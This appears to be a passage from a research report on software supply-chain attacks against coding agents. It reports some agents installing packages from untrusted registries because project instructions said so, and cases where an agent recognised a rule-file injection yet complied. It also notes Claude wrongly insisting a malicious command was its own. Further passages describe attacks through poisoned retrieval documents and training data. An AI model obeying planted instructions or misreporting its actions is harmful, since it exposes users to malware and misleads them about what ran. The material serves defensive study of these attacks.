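An agent may install a false package because someone else wrote its name into a project's instructions. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with nine pairings of a model with a coding agent. They asked each agent to set up a Python project and install what the project needed, but did not mention security. Some instructions named lookalikes of 40 real packages, and others led the agent to an untrusted source. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent avoided the false package or flagged it before installing anything.

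| Agent and model | Misspelled name (of 30) | Changed or missing hyphen (of 30) | Lookalike with a persuasive explanation (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Untrusted outside registry (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
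| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 30 | 29 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 29 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

The agents recognised obvious misspellings almost every time. They also caught every lookalike in the 270 runs where the false name was in the project's formal list of dependencies. Changed hyphens were harder to catch, probably because many real package names differ in the same way.

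Across all 1,080 runs with lookalike names, the agents installed the false package 91 times. In 68 of those runs the agent noticed the problem afterwards, which could be too late because a package can run code during installation. (Running agents in isolation would limit the damage.)

Agents were much worse at questioning where a package came from. Most of them installed packages from an untrusted registry if the project's instructions told them to. The same model could also behave differently in different agents. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the untrusted outside registry in all ten runs in Copilot CLI but never in Claude Code. When the registry was on the developer's own machine, Opus 4.8 refused in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI.

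Warnings helped only with the danger they described. With a detailed warning about names and sources, the Codex models caught a hidden registry in 93% of runs, up from 0%. The warning had no effect on whether they installed versions with known security flaws. Bagmar and Saraf report that an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the remaining gaps.

Attackers can also put false package names into the standing instructions that agents read. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies this for "skills", files that teach an agent how to do a type of task. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies it for files that set a project's coding rules. The agent recognised the attack and refused in 16 of the failed attacks, but in three successful ones it recognised the attack and complied anyway.

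### Real attacks and researchers' demonstrations

The clearest evidence that invented package names lead to real installations is an experiment reported in *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news article. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered a placeholder package on npm under a name that coding agents had repeatedly invented. Within weeks, 237 GitHub repositories had downloaded it. The experiment shows that an attacker could have reached those projects, not that one did.

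*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) shows that agents also invent the names of code repositories and skills, which an attacker could register. The news site SecurityWeek covered the technique as "HalluSquatting" in Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026). Despite the headline, the work was a demonstration by researchers.

*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. The packages ran their harmful code when a program imported them. The article says the campaign exploited AI hallucinations, but that link is unconfirmed, and plausible package names could also fool people.

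According to 張, attackers linked to North Korea have tried to influence models more directly. In a campaign that began in September 2025, they published working packages with documentation written to persuade models to recommend them. These packages installed others that contained the harmful code. This attack doesn't depend on invented names.

Churchill describes a case closer to slopsquatting. An engineer at the software company Softjourn reportedly almost installed a package whose name an agent had invented and an attacker had then registered. The engineer stopped after seeing that the package's repository was only a few days old. The account is second-hand, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

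The case of the invented npm name later used for malware is better documented, but Churilov doesn't report any victims or show that the attacker got the name from a model. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a developer installing malware because a model invented the package's name. Such cases would be easy to miss, because the installation record would show only that someone installed an existing package.

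## What happens when a package has the expected name but hidden behaviour?

A package can do everything its name and documentation suggest and also do something harmful. This kind of backdoored package is harder to catch than one with an invented or lookalike name, because everything a developer normally checks is accurate.

Suppose a package's `find_largest` function returns the largest number in a list but also sends the list to a stranger. Its name and docstring are accurate but incomplete. They don't contradict the code, whereas in the renaming experiments a careful reader could find a contradiction between the name and the code. A test that expects 8 for `[3, 8, 5]` passes, and ordinary tests rarely check whether a function does anything else.

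An attacker who alters an established package gains its existing users. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, which still have to attract victims. If the malware is in a new version of a popular package, people install it through routine updates.

### XZ Utils and the slow logins

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. In March 2024, the developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins to his machines were using too much processor time. A failed login that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ's compression library, liblzma (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

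People who read XZ's public source code saw an ordinary compression library. Most of the backdoor was obfuscated and stored in files that looked like test data, and a line needed to activate it was only in the release archives. Reading the code of the login server, OpenSSH, wouldn't have helped either, because OpenSSH doesn't use XZ's library, liblzma, directly. Several Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to load another library, which loads liblzma.

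During a login, the hidden code replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check keys. Freund hadn't worked out exactly what the replacement did, but thought it probably gave an outsider some form of access. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, apparently to make analysis harder.

The two affected releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, and Freund reported no break-ins. The discovery depended partly on luck, since he might not have noticed a faster backdoor. Freund says he isn't a security researcher, and he found the backdoor while investigating the delay and some memory errors.

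### Two hours of altered npm packages

In September 2025, attackers posing as npm support tricked a maintainer into giving them access to his account. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk*, the attackers then published malicious updates to 18 packages, including the widely used `debug` and `chalk`. Developers saw new versions of familiar packages from the usual account.

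The added code changed cryptocurrency addresses in web browsers to redirect payments to the attackers. Node.js Security's *Security Advisory for qix npm supply-chain compromise affecting debug* describes the code as largely inert on servers, so tests run outside a browser would probably have shown nothing unusual.

A University of Calgary course blog, citing Aikido Security, reports that the company's monitoring flagged the code within minutes. The packages stayed available for about two hours. The confirmed financial harm seems small compared with the packages' reach. sathishcodes' *Post-Mortem*, a personal blog post and so a weak source, puts the attackers' takings at about five cents.

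### An email tool that copied every message

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. The npm package `postmark-mcp` was an MCP server, a program that provides such tools, and it let AI assistants send email through the company Postmark. It worked, but from version 1.0.16 one added line of code sent a blind copy of every email to an outsider. An assistant using the tool would see only that its email had been sent.

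Postmark confirms that the package stole users' emails and says the company was not involved. Postmark had an official MCP server with the same name on GitHub but had not published it on npm. The security company Koi found the backdoor when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. According to Koi, the attacker had copied Postmark's code and added the malicious line.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outsider, but calls this a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing about 300 organisations that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Other accounts suggest that this is too high. Paubox, an email security company, reports only 1,643 downloads in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and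 the harmful version to 17 September. If so, users had two days to come to trust the package, much less than Koi's account implies. None of these accounts includes a count of actual victims.

Attackers have since used the same approach with agents' skill files. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that they cloned existing skills and added code to steal credentials later.

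### LiteLLM and the coding tool that updated itself

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI under its real name. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably obtained the credentials to do this through Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its release process. The malicious code was not in the project's public source code, so a developer could not have found it by reading that code.

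The malicious versions searched for passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. One version did this whenever Python started, even if no program loaded LiteLLM, as the programmer Simon Willison explains on his blog.

The attack reached a developer at the company FutureSearch through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, Cursor automatically started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. The program that launched the server downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The attack worked without deceiving a language model or relying on one to choose the package.

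The developer noticed the malware only because it had a bug. Each copy of Python it started launched another, until about 11,000 processes had frozen the computer. When the developer showed Claude the beginning of a suspicious command, Claude wrongly insisted that the command was its own. After more questions, Claude found the package and confirmed the attack by reproducing it in an isolated container.

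LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says it took 2 hours and 32 minutes to quarantine them and reports more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's longer period fits its count better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would have produced only 68,000 in 40 minutes. A separate analysis that Willison describes counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Many downloads come from automated systems, so none of these figures is a count of victims, and none of the accounts gives the number of people who lost credentials.

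The altered package can also be the coding agent itself. In February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a new version of the agent Cline on npm. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that the only change was an extra installation step, which installed an unrelated, harmless program called OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours. The attacker could have installed malware the same way.

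A more harmful example came from a fake start-up programme called Apex, which distributed a coding agent copied from an existing one. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm*, reports that 1,351 of the copy's 1,363 files were identical to the original. The altered agent sent users' prompts and the files it read through the attackers' server. In a test by Elastic Security Labs, the contents of a local file reached that server after the agent read the file once.

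### Poisoned documentation

In the study of changed Python libraries, models wrote better code when the prompt included documentation. An attacker can exploit this by planting false documentation where a coding assistant will look. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether such documents could make a model recommend a package of the attacker's choice.

Ye and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. They planted documents in a database of code examples to recommend a false package, and wrote them so that the search program would rank them highly and models would follow the advice. The attacker in their scenario can add documents but can't change the model or see users' questions in advance.

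The experiment used 21 false package names in Python, Rust and JavaScript. Many added a reassuring word or a version number to a popular library's name, and some were the names of real malicious packages. An attack counted as successful if the model's code imported the false package. The table shows the average published success rate for each language, with each name weighted equally.

| Model | Python (12 names) | Rust (5 names) | JavaScript (4 names) |
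|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but this is true of only some models and names. The false version of matplotlib succeeded 68% of the time with GPT-4o mini and between 3% and 27% of the time with the other five models. Only one of the five false names for seaborn exceeded 50%, and it did so with two of the models, even though it contained the word "malware". The seaborn results are consistent with a test of only 15 questions, so small differences between names mean little.

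Ye and colleagues attribute the low JavaScript rates to the variety of ways JavaScript programs can load packages. Another likely reason is that the models saw fewer poisoned documents. On average, about two of the ten documents in a JavaScript prompt were poisoned, compared with four to nine in most Python and Rust prompts.

Even simple, unoptimised false advice succeeded 13% of the time on average with GPT-4o mini across the 12 Python names, compared with 33% for the full method. The attacker also needed few poisoned documents. In a test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack began to work when they made up about 0.01% of the database, or 3% of the documents about matplotlib.

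Quality checks on the generated code didn't reveal the attack. Ye and colleagues ran a security scanner and two tools that look for errors and style problems, and found no significant difference between code written with clean documents and code written with poisoned ones. This is unsurprising, because the harmful part would be inside the package rather than in the code that imports it.

The experiment measures only what models recommend. For an infection to occur, an attacker would have to get documents into a database that a real assistant searches, and a user would have to install the package. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and in the main tests they couldn't investigate a package before recommending it. The rates show that false documentation can override a model's usual choice of library, but they are a poor estimate of the risk to someone using a current agent.

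### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also try to influence a model before anyone uses it. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on programs that suggest code as a developer types. The aim was to make these programs suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chose. For example, a program might suggest a real encryption function with a setting that weakens the encryption. The code would run and its function names would be accurate, so it could pass an ordinary test.

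Schuster and colleagues tested systems based on Pythia and GPT-2, two early language models. They either added a few specially written files to the training data or trained the finished model further on those files. Both methods worked, and the researchers could also target the attack so that the insecure suggestion appeared much more often in files from a particular project or developer. Existing defences were largely ineffective.

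Targeting makes this kind of attack hard to detect, because a model could behave normally in general tests and still give bad advice to one company. Poisoning the training data also leaves no false document in the prompt for a user to find. The 2020 results show that the attack is possible, but not how easily it would work on a model from 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and companies now train models on far more data and with additional stages of training.

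*FDI* (2024) later studied another way to attack code-generating systems, through the feedback users give them. The deceptive names in NameTrap had a similar influence on code models without any access to training.

### What a signature or a record of origin establishes

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a file, but not that the person was honest or that the file is safe. In the discussion that followed Freund's report, Liguori (2024) wrote in *Re* that the XZ attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. A valid signature would therefore have offered no protection.

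Since 2024, PyPI has supported attestations, which are signed statements that link a package to its source code and the system that built it. This helps because a package can contain malicious code that isn't in its public source. Willison notes that the malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching release on GitHub, and suggests treating this mismatch as a warning sign.

An attacker who controls the build system can produce genuine provenance for a malicious package. On 11 May 2026, attackers used the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that these versions carried valid provenance. The provenance records correctly showed where the packages came from. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, the added code stole credentials. The software company Grafana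 Labs has confirmed that the attack reached it the same day.

The system that issues or checks these records can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a flaw in how npm confirms which project may publish a package.

Better account security would prevent many attacks, but not those by trusted insiders. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 attacks on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025, as summarised by Willison. Five began with phishing and about five with stolen long-lived credentials. In three others, a maintainer had given control to someone who later proved untrustworthy. That person could have signed a malicious release correctly and included the harmful code in the public source.

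### What pinning a version establishes

Pinning, which means telling the installer to use a specific version instead of the newest one, would have protected most LiteLLM users. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. People who used the project's official Docker image, a ready-made installation with pinned packages, were unaffected. According to the analysis Willison describes, 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had no pin that excluded the malicious versions.

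Pinning a package to a version number offers weak protection, because a registry may allow new files to be added under an old version. PyPI partly addressed this in July 2026 by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. It also recommends lock files that record a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash, and the installer can reject it.

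A matching hash shows that a developer has received the same file as before, even if that file contains a backdoor. Someone who pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.16 would have received the same email-copying code every time. Koi points out that removing a package from the registry doesn't help people who have already installed it either.

### What waiting establishes

A waiting period, or "dependency cooldown", tells the installer to ignore versions published within a set period, such as the last three days. This gives other people time to find malware. A three-day wait would have excluded the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Cline and the 18 npm packages, because they were all removed or replaced within hours. By April 2026, the main Python and JavaScript installers supported cooldowns.

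Waiting works less well against an attacker who hides the code carefully. Freund noticed odd behaviour over several weeks before he found its cause, so a three-day wait would not have kept out the XZ backdoor. In *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, Arghire (2026) describes a campaign that has published eight malicious packages since August 2023. Some attackers also avoid running harmful code during installation, where scanners may look first. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package whose harmful code ran only when a program used it.

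Waiting also delays security fixes, which can leave a known flaw open to attackers. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scanner that identifies urgent updates, and some update tools already exempt those updates from the wait.

A package's age is useful evidence of its safety only if someone has examined its behaviour since its release. The developer who reported the LiteLLM malware had installed it within minutes of its release, which gives some support to the objection that nobody will discover malware if everybody waits. But Aikido's monitoring caught the altered npm packages without waiting for a victim to notice, and Koi's software flagged `postmark-mcp` because its behaviour changed.

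## How can running code show what it does?

Running a function on a chosen input shows what it does with that input, whatever its name suggests. One wrong result proves that a name or docstring is inaccurate. Correct results are weaker evidence, because the function may behave differently on untested inputs. The tester also has to know what the correct result would be, and a misleading name can distort that expectation.

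### A median that is sometimes wrong

Execution-based verification means checking a claim about code by running the code and observing the result. Take this function:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The tester first states the claim precisely enough for a result to contradict it. For a median function, the claim is that it returns the middle value of the sorted list or, if the list has an even number of values, the average of the two middle ones. The tester then chooses some inputs, such as `[3, 1, 2]` and `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and runs the function where it can do little harm, commonly in a container, which limits its access to the rest of the machine. During the run, the tester records what the function returns and any effects it has, such as changing a file or opening a network connection. The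 tester then compares these observations with a test oracle, the source of the expected answer, which here is the definition of the median.

For `[3, 1, 2]`, the function sorts the list to `[1, 2, 3]`, halves its length and rounds down to get 1, and returns the value at position 1, counting from 0. That value is 2, the correct median. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it returns the value at position 2, which is 3, but the median is 2.5. For any list of even length, the function returns the upper of the two middle values, so it is wrong unless those values are equal.

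Each of these example tests has one input and one expected output. A test suite of only odd-length lists would pass however many examples it contained. Someone who contributes misleading code can include a suite like that, so a reviewer should try inputs of their own.

The comparison also covers only what the tester observes, so a test that checks only the return value would miss a hidden effect like the leak in the earlier `find_largest` package.

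### Where the expected answer comes from

Running the code above shows that it returns 3, but whether 3 is a mistake depends on the oracle. The code would be correct if it were named `median_high`, like the function in Python's standard library that returns the upper middle value.

Testers often take the expected result from the docstring or the name, which is risky if either may be false. If the docstring is wrong and the code is right, a test based on the docstring will fail, and a developer or agent may change the code to match it. If an attacker has written a docstring that presents harmful behaviour as intended, the test will pass. Such tests only compare the code with its description. To check whether the code does what a user needs, testers need an independent source, such as a published standard, another implementation or the user's own requirements.

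A coding agent can run code, observe its behaviour correctly, and still be misled by a name about what the code is meant to do. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tested a class called `LookupDict` in the Python library requests. Because of the class's name and because it was built on Python's dictionary type, `dict`, the agent tested whether it behaved like a dictionary. It didn't, so the agent reported a bug. A user had raised the same issue in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to work like a dictionary.

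Programmers seem to be poor at reviewing the oracles that models write. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged statements that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written about what the results of 26 short functions must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than guessing. They were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5.

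Adding an explanation in ordinary language gave no overall benefit. When an explanation left out part of the statement, the programmers were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

One of the functions returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it should return `[1]`. An incorrect statement required `[1, 1]` instead, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake. Running the statement on those two lists would have exposed it. A tester can check an oracle like this one the same way as any other code, by trying it on cases where the answer is known.

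### Testing a rule instead of single answers

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input. It has a generator, which produces inputs at random, and an oracle, which checks the rule for each one. In Python, programmers usually write such tests with the Hypothesis library. It tries 100 inputs by default and, when one fails, searches for a smaller failing input so that the problem is easier to see.

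The rule a test checks has to be strict enough to catch the bug. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that accidentally drops any value equal to the one it uses to divide the list, so repeated values disappear. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will never detect this, and would even accept a function that always returned an empty list. The test must also check that the output contains the same values as the input, each the same number of times.

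*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) classifies oracles by what they compare. A contract oracle checks one call against a stated condition. A metamorphic oracle compares two calls whose inputs differ in a known way, and a differential oracle compares the output with that of an independent implementation. The table applies some rules of each kind to the faulty `median` function on the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]`.

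| Rule | Oracle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The result lies between the smallest and largest values | Contract | Passes |
| Reversing the list doesn't change the result | Metamorphic | Passes |
| Changing the sign of every number changes only the sign of the result | Metamorphic | Fails: returns −2 where the rule requires −3 |
| The result matches that of Python's `statistics.median` | Differential | Fails: returns 3 where the library returns 2.5 |

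The sign rule reveals the fault without anyone working out the right answer. Flipping the numbers' signs reverses their order, so the upper middle value becomes the lower one, and the function picks the other number.

Differential testing is useful when two pieces of software should agree. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of Clang, a C compiler with a built-in function that rounds a memory address down to a multiple of a given number. The compiler can calculate the result in advance or leave the calculation to the finished program, and the results should match. In one case, both methods gave the same rounded position, but reading the data there gave 0 in the finished program and 1 in the compiler's calculation. Differential testing can't detect a mistake that both versions share, and it doesn't show which version is wrong when they disagree.

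### How many tests would miss the fault?

Suppose a function misbehaves on a share *p* of the inputs that a generator produces. One random test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of inputs that reveal the fault | Number of tests | Chance that every test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 37% |
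| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) | 1,000,000 | 99.98% |

To bring the chance of missing a rare fault down to 5%, a tester needs about 3/*p* tests, where *p* is the chance that a single test triggers the fault. If one input in 2<sup>32</sup> triggers it, that is about 13 billion tests, which would take less than four hours at a million per second. If only one in 2<sup>64</sup> does, the same computer would need about 1.75 million years.

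The share *p* depends on the generator as well as the function. If a generator produces lists of random length with widely varying numbers, about half the lists will reveal the fault in `median`, and ten tests will all miss it only about once in a thousand times. This is the error rate of the reliable check in the earlier calculation about when to distrust a name. But if the generator produces only lists of three numbers, *p* is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the fault.

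Accidental faults often affect a large share of ordinary inputs. An attacker can make this share, *p*, as small as they like, for example by writing harmful code that runs only when the input is one secret value. Random tests will almost never hit that value. A tester has a better chance of finding the trigger by looking in the code for comparisons with unusual values, or by checking which lines the tests never ran.

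### Do tests written by models find real faults?

The SchrodingerRepo experiment gave only suggestive evidence that running code protects agents from bad names. Studies of agents that write tests show more directly what running code can reveal.

Jing and colleagues tested whether agents could find 365 bugs that the researchers had put into 40 real Python libraries. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests did not detect and that generic random inputs would almost never trigger. To find one, an agent had to work out a rule from the documentation and write a generator aimed at the right kind of input. A bug counted as found if the agent's test failed on the faulty library and passed once the researchers removed that bug.

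When prompted to write property-based tests, the agents found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. With a more open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 tended to stop after exposing one bug, even when the library contained several. Different models missed different bugs, and the original eight models together reliably found 99.5% of all the bugs. Running a second model can therefore help more than running the first one again.

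These rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary bugs, because Jing and colleagues removed problems that two reference models had solved completely. But the documentation was accurate and was the only oracle. An attacker who could falsify it would make the task much harder.

Nobody knows how many bugs a real library contains, so researchers measure how many of an agent's reports are correct. Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules, tested them with Hypothesis and re-examined each failure before reporting it. It made 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% of those 50 to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

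One of these bugs came from a slightly unexpected behaviour of Python's familiar `.sort()` method, which sorts a list in place and returns `None`. A tool for Amazon's cloud services had a function called `item_hash`, which should calculate different values for different inputs. It used the result of `.sort()`, so it processed `None` instead of the sorted list and gave every list the same value. A reader who assumes that `.sort()` returns the list will see nothing wrong, but comparing the results for two different lists reveals the problem.

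Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including compilers, databases and system software. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports others had filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136, fixed 23 and rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest.

One confirmed type of evidence came from the manual of cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to the manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day starting from Sunday, so a job should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared its output with that of `cronnext`, which lists when jobs will run. For a period starting on a Sunday, `cronnext` also listed midnight on Monday.

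However, most failing tests were false alarms. The researchers examined a random sample of 30 distinct failures and found that only 9 revealed real faults (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%). Maaz and colleagues' figure of 56% is higher partly because their agent had already discarded failures it considered false alarms. When a model's test fails, that is a good reason to look more closely, but a developer who accepted every failure as proof of a fault would change a lot of correct code.

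Much of the agent's value came from documentation, which was the source of the rule in 78% of its tests. Traditional fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs, mostly look for crashes. On the two compilers, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results in programs that kept running, which a tool that only checks for crashes can't detect. A misleading API is also likely to cause wrong results without a crash.

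Feedback from running code can also improve the programs that models write. Maaz and colleagues describe earlier work by He and colleagues (2025), in which one model writes a program and another writes property-based tests from the problem description. Returning the failures to the first model improved its programs more than feedback from example tests did. The property-based tests were based on the description rather than the program, so a misleading name in the program could not affect them.

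In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) used 300 programming tasks to test a system that combined current library documentation with automatic checks. The system compiled each program, checked that its imports worked and sent any errors back to the model. Compared with a plain prompt, it reduced library-related errors by 38.1% for GPT-5 and 54.6% for Mistral, and the reductions for three other models fell between these figures.

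This is only partial evidence for running code, because the documentation accounts for some of the improvement and the system compiled the programs without running their main logic. A successful import shows that a name exists but gives little information about what the library does. The system also automatically installed missing packages after confirming they were on PyPI, so it could have installed one that an attacker had registered under an invented name.

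### Can a model judge a change by reading alone?

Running code takes time and can be dangerous, so it would help if models could reliably tell from the text whether an edit changes a program's behaviour. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could do this, using 4,500 pairs of short Python programs. The second program in each pair was the first with one to five edits. In half the pairs, every edit preserved the behaviour, for example by giving a variable a neutral name or adding a block that never runs. In the other half, exactly one edit changed the behaviour, for example by swapping plus and minus signs, or "and" and "or".

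The models reasoned step by step but could not run anything. They had to say whether the two programs were equivalent, identify the edit that changed the behaviour, and list all the edits in a possible order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Are the programs equivalent? | Which edit changed the behaviour? | What were all the edits, in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 99.7 | 93.5 | 26.8 |
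| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.2 | 97.1 | 39.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 94.7 | 54.4 | 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 55.5 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

The two strongest models nearly always detected when the behaviour had changed, and usually identified the edit responsible. Mistral was also good at detecting changes but couldn't identify the responsible edit in almost half the cases, so a correct verdict doesn't show that a model has understood the change. GPT-4.1 nano answered "not equivalent" almost every time and recognised only 12% of the equivalent pairs. A developer using it to review harmless edits would get false alarms for nearly all of them.

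Without written reasoning, and with no worked example in the prompt, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 88.0% on the first question and from 93.5% to 43.5% on the second.

A good model can therefore often judge small edits to short programs by reading the code. But the programs tested were introductory exercises, the harmful edits were crude, and none of the new names was misleading. A backdoor designed to look harmless would be harder to recognise.

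No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first, ignores its result and then returns 1. Checking whether the second program is equivalent to one that just returns 1 means checking whether the first eventually stops. A procedure that could always judge equivalence could therefore tell whether any program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Automatic proofs of equivalence exist only for restricted kinds of program.

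Running code avoids part of this problem because a single input that produces different results proves that two programs differ. SCRBench depends on this for its labels. A failed test makes the label "not equivalent" certain, but "equivalent" means only that the edits were designed to be harmless and the tests still passed.

Researchers who rewrite code often run tests to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of rewrite everywhere it would fit in three Python projects, then ran all the projects' tests. No rewrite changed the outcome of any of the 42,971 tests. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove the rewrites were harmless, because they could have changed behaviour that the tests don't cover.

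### Watching a package while it runs

An unfamiliar package's effects on the computer can matter more than the values it returns. Dynamic analysis means running the package in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and recording those effects.

Installation is an obvious time to watch a package's behaviour. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that npm automatically runs any installation scripts a package declares, with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages declare such scripts, but attackers use them heavily. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of 219 newly discovered malicious PyPI packages attacked during installation and another 4.2% when a program imported them. The rest attacked only when a program used them. One detector found all of these packages, so attacks that are harder to notice may be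 more common than the figures suggest.

The best-known public system, Package Analysis from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), monitors registries for new packages, runs each one in a sandbox and stores the results in a database for inspection. Brown and Wheeler (2022) announced a prototype in *Introducing Package Analysis* and reported that it had identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in a month.

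*Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that installs a package, imports it and then executes its code. The system records the commands the package runs, the files it opens and the internet addresses it contacts. It gets this information from system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file. Most packages have no good reason to read a user's private login keys during installation, so that would be a strong warning sign whatever the package's name.

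Vu and colleagues extended the system and tested it on a malicious version of a cryptocurrency library, after adding more harmful code to it. The system recorded the attack, but the keys stored in the sandbox also reached the attacker's server. A sandbox protects the computer around it, but a package with network access can still steal anything inside, so testers should put only fake passwords and keys in the sandbox. Cutting off the network would be safer, but some attacks would then do nothing.

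#### Detection rates and false alarms

A recording shows what a package did, but a person or program still has to decide whether that was harmful. Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2026), in *eDySec*, trained a neural network to do this using records of 14,271 PyPI packages, about half of them malicious. The records covered file access, network traffic, system calls and the installation of other packages. On packages not used in training, the network wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless ones and missed 1.02% of the malicious ones. An earlier system wrongly flagged 3.23% and missed 4.77% on the same data.

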